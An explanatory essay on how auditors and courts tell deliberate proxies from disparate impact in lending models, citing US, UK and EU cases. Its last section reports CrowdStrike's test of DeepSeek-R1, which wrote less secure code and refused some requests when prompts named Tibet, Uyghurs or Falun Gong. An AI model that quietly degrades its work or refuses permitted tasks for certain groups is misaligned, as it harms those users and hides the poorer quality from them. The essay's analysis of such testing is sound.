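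A developer who feeds every column of a file into a model may use ethnicity without wanting to harm anyone. A manager who wants fewer minority customers can use a proxy instead of ethnicity. Staff may also know about a disparity and regret it.

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, including by choosing a proxy for that purpose. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. A disparate-impact claim can succeed even if nobody knew about the effect or wanted it.

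### Four histories of one leaf

At least four histories could have produced the bank's leaf:

| History | What happened | Did managers know? | Was it their purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rule | The bank found that renters new to their jobs defaulted more often, and began to mark them down | No | No |
| Careless data | The bank's software looks up credit histories by address. It fails for many renters who have just moved for work, and treats them as having no history | No | No |
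| Tolerated effect | An analyst reported the disparity, but managers kept the rule because it reduced defaults | Yes | No |
| Deliberate proxy | A manager wanted fewer minority customers and asked for a neutral-looking rule that would exclude them | Yes | Yes |

All four histories could produce the same tree. Comparing ethnic groups within the leaf does not help either, because both groups have a refusal rate of 50%. That comparison might reveal a bank that used ethnicity directly, but not one that used a proxy.

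The leaf alone is weak evidence of a deliberate proxy. If three of every 100 banks with such a leaf have a deliberate proxy, then an auditor who knows only that a bank has the leaf should put the probability at 3%, however large the gap. Then an investigator finds an email asking which criteria would "change the kind of customer we get". If such an email exists at half of the banks with a deliberate proxy and at 1% of the others, the expected number of banks with the email is 1.5 among the three with a proxy and 0.97 among the 97 without, so the probability rises to 61%. The email is informative because it is much more likely to exist at a bank with a deliberate proxy than at one without.

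### From numbers to purpose in US courts

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution binds governments, not private banks, but the Supreme Court has explained carefully what counts as a discriminatory purpose in its rulings on the clause. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977), a developer wanted to build 190 homes for people with low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb where 27 of about 64,000 residents were Black. The village refused to rezone the land. The Court required proof that a racially discriminatory purpose was a motivating factor, though not necessarily the only one, and found that the developer had not proved this.

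The Court treated the effect on Black residents as a starting point and listed other evidence to examine, including the history of the decision, the events just before it, departures from normal procedure, and what officials said or wrote at the time. The village had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959 and had followed its usual procedures. The Court said the case would have been very different if the village had allowed apartments on the land until it heard about the project.

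The same refusal could still break a different law. Illinois Issues' *Judicial Rulings* (1977) reported that the Court sent the case back to the appeals court to consider the Fair Housing Act. The appeals court then held that the Act covers discriminatory effects as well as purposes.

In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether knowing that a rule will disadvantage a group proves intent to discriminate. Massachusetts's hiring rule ranked every veteran who passed a civil service examination above every non-veteran, and over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score on one examination but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. *Discriminatory Impact and Intent Under the Equal Protection Clause* (Weinzweig, 1983) describes *Feeney* as the first sex discrimination case under the clause to depend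 directly on the impact of a neutral law.

The legislators must have known the rule would hurt women. The Court still upheld it, because a discriminatory purpose means choosing or reaffirming a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A tree grown on the state's hiring records might well split on veteran status. The non-veteran leaf would contain nearly all the women but also many men, since 46% of the men the state appointed between 1963 and 1973 were not veterans. The Court reasoned that the rule disadvantaged too many men to be a cover for preferring men.

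The Court accepted that a law's inevitable harm can support a strong inference that lawmakers wanted it, but called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". In this case, the law's history suggested a different purpose, since Massachusetts had first adopted a preference to help Civil War veterans. Justice Marshall's dissent differed largely on which side should lose when the evidence of purpose is unclear. He argued that when a law has such a severe and foreseeable effect, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in its choice.

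*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) shows how hard the test can be to meet. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. Courts had imposed death sentences in 11% of cases with white victims and 1% of cases with Black victims. After adjustment for 39 other variables, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The gap was especially clear among cases of middling severity, such as McCleskey's, where the rates were 34% for white victims and 14% for Black victims.

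The Court assumed that the study was statistically valid but ruled against McCleskey, five to four, because he had not shown that anyone who decided his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. A well-measured disparity in a subgroup may therefore be strong evidence about a system without proving discriminatory intent in a particular decision.

#### When numbers can support a finding of intent

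Statistics carry more weight when the question is whether an employer regularly discriminated. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government sued a trucking company under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. Black people made up 5% of the company's 6,472 employees but only 8 of its 1,828 long-distance drivers (0.4%), all hired after the lawsuit began. The government also described more than 40 individual incidents of discrimination. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of intentional discrimination and noted that refining the statistics could not explain away "the inexorable zero", meaning the near-absence of minority long-distance drivers.

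A few weeks later, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the Court stated that gross disparities can sometimes be enough by themselves to establish an initial case of a discriminatory pattern. The employer then has a chance to rebut it. The case also shows how much depends on the comparison group. In two school years, the district, in the suburbs of St. Louis, hired 15 Black teachers among 405 new teachers. The Court compared this with the number that hiring without regard to race would produce on average:

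```
Standard deviations below expectation = (np − x) / √(np(1 − p))
```

Here n is the number of people hired, p is the share of qualified teachers who are Black, and x is the number of Black teachers hired.

| Area from which the district could hire | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires | Standard deviations below expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County and the city | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 |
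| The county without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 |

The Court regarded a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. Chance was a very poor explanation for the gap if the comparison area included the city, but a plausible one if it did not. The Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide which area was right, among other questions. An auditor who compares a leaf with "everyone else" makes a similar choice of comparison group.

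In McCleskey's case, the Court explained why it accepted statistical disparities as evidence of intent in employment cases but not in his. An employment case usually involves fewer decision-makers and fewer relevant variables, and the employer can explain its decisions. Many different prosecutors and juries had made the decisions in the Georgia cases. This reasoning suggests that, in an audit, a disparity across thousands of decisions under one bank's central policy is better evidence of intent than the same disparity across hundreds of independent lenders.

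### The causal link in disparate-impact cases

The Supreme Court first accepted disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required its manual labourers to have a high school diploma and satisfactory scores on two intelligence tests. A lower court had found no racist purpose, and the workers did not challenge that finding. The workers still won because the company could not show that the requirements were related to how well people did the work.

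*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) extended this approach to the Fair Housing Act. A non-profit group argued that Texas had awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, but that a claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the plaintiff can identify a policy that causes the disparity. This "robust causality requirement" protects defendants from liability for disparities they did not create.

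A case under this approach has three steps. First, the plaintiff must identify a policy and show that it causes the disparity. The defendant can then show that the policy is necessary to achieve a valid interest. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another available policy would serve the same needs with less disparate impact. In 2016, the trial court ruled against the Texas group at the first step because the group had not shown that a specific policy caused the disparity.

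A leaf identifies a group of applicants but not a policy that caused their refusals, so a tree alone cannot meet the causality requirement. If the invented bank marks down renters who are new to their jobs, an auditor can rerun its decisions without that rule. If the refusal rate in the leaf then falls to 12.5%, the rate for minority applicants falls from 35% to 12.5%, the same as for everyone else, so the rule accounts for the whole disparity. If failed address searches caused the refusals instead, removing the rule would not change the refusal rate, and the auditor would have to correct the searches and rerun the decisions.

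Some models combine their inputs in ways that make it hard to isolate one rule. Under Title VII, a court in an employment case may treat the whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

The Justices disagreed about whether the law should allow disparate-impact claims. In his dissent in *Inclusive Communities*, Justice Thomas argued that acting "because of" race requires race to be the reason for the action, so a neutral rule without a discriminatory motive is lawful. The majority read the Act as also covering the consequences of housing practices. It insisted on proof of causation, partly because it shared a concern that broad liability could push organisations towards racial quotas. But it also saw these claims as a way to counter "disguised animus". A plaintiff may be able to successfully challenge a deliberate proxy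 by showing that it has no valid business use, even without direct evidence of intent.

### The law in late 2026

The US government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, according to the law firm Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). In December 2025, the Department of Justice removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of federal funds, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

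The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, made the largest change for lenders. In April 2026, its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* removed the "effects test" from those rules and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the GAO, the federal audit office. The CFPB had already told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

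Other agencies have made or proposed similar changes. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act and leaving the question to the courts. In August, it proposed a similar change to its rules for organisations that receive HUD funds. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims the same month (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

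These changes leave much of the law in place. Agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so people can still sue over disparate impact in housing and jobs. The CFPB's rule does not affect claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law, according to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026). The rule still forbids lenders from intentionally using neutral criteria as proxies, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. Lenders may still monitor outcomes by demographic group, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

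The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May to challenge the CFPB's rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit in October, by the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts.

Some states are moving the other way. In September, 14 state attorneys general affirmed in guidance that civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to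 block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The invented bank's rule about renters could therefore expose it to a claim in one state even if federal lending regulators took no interest.

Under the UK's Equality Act 2010 and the EU's Race Equality Directive, *indirect discrimination* does not require intent. It occurs when a neutral rule or practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

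In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that the Home Office, a government department, required staff to pass before promotion. The pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was 40% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody could explain why. The court held that the claimants had to show that the test put the group at a disadvantage, but not why it did. An auditor may therefore have useful evidence once an experiment links a leaf's outcome rate to a rule, even if the reason for the link is unknown.

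### What a search adds and what it costs

The *Hazelwood* guideline of two or three standard deviations suits a comparison chosen in advance. A disparity found by searching through subgroups needs to be confirmed in new records before it carries the same weight.

US courts have faced this problem in age discrimination cases. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), laid-off workers argued that the company's layoffs had disproportionately affected people aged 50 or over, a subgroup of the workers aged 40 or over whom the law protects. Their expert had compared several age cut-offs. The trial judge excluded this evidence, partly because the expert had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed subgroup claims, which three other appeals courts had rejected, and ordered the judge to reconsider the evidence. It noted that failing to make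 the correction may sometimes reduce the weight of the evidence without making it inadmissible. One argument against subgroup claims is that plaintiffs could keep moving the cut-off until they found a disparity.

Fresh data can show that a gap is real, but not that anyone meant to target the group. Suppose a tree has a leaf with a high refusal rate, made up of women aged 34 to 41 who rent and applied by phone. A manager is unlikely to have targeted this group; several ordinary rules probably overlap there. But if a leaf's boundary is at exactly 24 months in the job, and an internal memo proposes the same boundary to "improve the customer mix", the match is hard to dismiss as coincidence.

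A search can also provide a lead that overall figures would not. An investigator who knows that the refusals are concentrated among renters new to their jobs can ask who introduced the relevant rule, when, and which alternatives they considered. If the auditor fixed the variables and settings before running the search, the bank will find it harder to argue that a hostile analyst went looking for that group.

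### What knowledge of an audit changes

After managers receive an audit report, they can no longer claim that they don't know about the disparity. But the report is not evidence of what they knew earlier. If the bank adopted its rule in 2019 and received the audit in 2026, the audit cannot show why the bank adopted the rule. A report on an analyst's computer also doesn't show that the people responsible for the rule had read it.

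Keeping the rule after the audit is a new decision, and the definition of purpose in *Feeney* covers decisions to reaffirm a policy. Managers who keep the rule because it prevents defaults are still acting in spite of the disparity, not because of it. If they cannot give a reason, or their own figures contradict the one they give, the inference that they wanted the disparity is stronger.

In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff does not have to prove knowledge, but an audit can still weaken the defence by identifying another rule that would, say, keep the default rate at 4% and halve the gap in refusals. Under Title VII, an employer that refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact can be liable even if its current practice serves a business need. The hypothetical bank might face a similar argument under a state lending law.

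An organisation may therefore prefer not to audit itself. US lending rules reduce this incentive by letting a lender keep the results of some voluntary self-tests confidential if it corrects any likely violations. The test has to create information that is not already in the lender's files, for example by sending people to pose as applicants, so a tree grown on existing loan records does not qualify.

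British public bodies have a duty to consider how their policies affect equality, and they can breach it by failing to investigate those effects. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not need to find that the software was biased.

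### Evidence of purpose

Because people rarely write down an unlawful purpose, investigators usually have to combine several kinds of evidence. Each also has possible innocent explanations:

| Evidence | What would suggest purpose | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Minutes or emails give the effect on a group as a reason for the rule | The writers were discussing how to reduce the effect |
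| Timing | The rule appeared soon after more members of the group began to apply | Defaults rose at the same time |
| Design choices | The criterion predicts ethnicity well and default poorly | The developer tested it badly |
| Departures from procedure | Managers skipped the usual tests or approvals | They were in a hurry |
| Exceptions | Staff waived the rule for other applicants but not for the group | The other applicants had stronger finances |
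| Ignored warnings | Managers received repeated reports and did nothing | The reports were unclear or went to the wrong people |
| Refused alternatives | Managers rejected an equally effective rule with a smaller disparity | The alternative cost more than it seemed to |

The design choice is often the easiest to check with data. Suppose the bank defends its rule against renters new to their jobs by saying that they default more often, but those who did receive loans defaulted no more often than other borrowers. The defence then looks weaker, but it could still be true, because the bank may have approved only the safest of these renters. The bank could find out whether the rule predicts default by running a small trial in which it lends to some of the applicants the rule would refuse.

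The 2015 EU case *CHEZ* combined several of these clues. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, compared with less than two metres elsewhere, and cited tampering as the reason. The EU's Court of Justice advised the Bulgarian court that it could consider the company's statements that Roma people did most of the tampering, and its failure to produce evidence of the damage. The difference in height alone would have been weaker evidence, because real tampering might have explained it.

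### The DeepSeek-R1 test

The same distinctions apply when a disparity appears in an AI system. The American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January 2025, and reported the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase in the instructions about who the code was for, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model rated the security of the code. It correctly judged whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 responses that a person had also rated.

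R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instructions had no added phrase. The rate was 27.2% when they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, a relative increase of 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied.

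The 27.2% rate for Tibet is probably a little too high if CrowdStrike chose it as one of the most striking results. Each version of the instructions had 250 responses. If all 120 versions with added phrases had a true rate of 19% and the responses were independent, the highest observed rate would still average about 25% or 26%. The significant results for several politically sensitive phrases are better evidence than the highest single rate. An auditor repeating the test should also hide those phrases from the model that rates the code, in case they affect its ratings.

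This was an input-change experiment, so if the differences hold up, the added phrases caused them. Of the four claims, it provides evidence of disparity and use, but it cannot show whether anyone at DeepSeek knew about the pattern before CrowdStrike published it, or wanted it.

CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values, because Chinese rules on generative AI require services to follow "core socialist values". The model might then have learned to associate certain names with something bad, and that association might have affected its code. Other researchers have found that training a model on one narrow behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated tasks.

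The refusals are better evidence of intent than the insecure code. A company that must avoid politically forbidden content has an obvious reason to train a model to refuse some requests. In some cases, R1's reasoning included a plan for an answer for Falun Gong, but the model then refused, even though the researchers ran it without an external filter. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reported the research, and its title fits the refusals better than the security flaws because no known rule requires bad code for a Tibetan bank.

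The flaws also give some reason to doubt sabotage. In one example with a Tibetan financial institution, R1 wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the code, handled users' data insecurely, and produced a program that was not valid PHP, the language it was meant to use. A saboteur would presumably want the program to run, so this looks more like generally poor work, though a single example cannot rule out a deliberate weakness elsewhere.

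Further tests could narrow down the cause. CrowdStrike's phrases included "run by the Islamic State", a group that developers in many countries would treat as dangerous. If that phrase weakened the code as much as "run by Uyghurs" did, a general association with danger would be a more plausible explanation than Chinese political training alone. Researchers with access to saved versions of R1 could also find when in training the gap first appeared. To show that the flaw was intentional, they would need more specific evidence, such as training examples that deliberately paired these names with insecure code, or instructions telling staff to create them. If DeepSeek confirmed the pattern and left it in later models, that would show that it tolerated the flaw, but not that it intended it.
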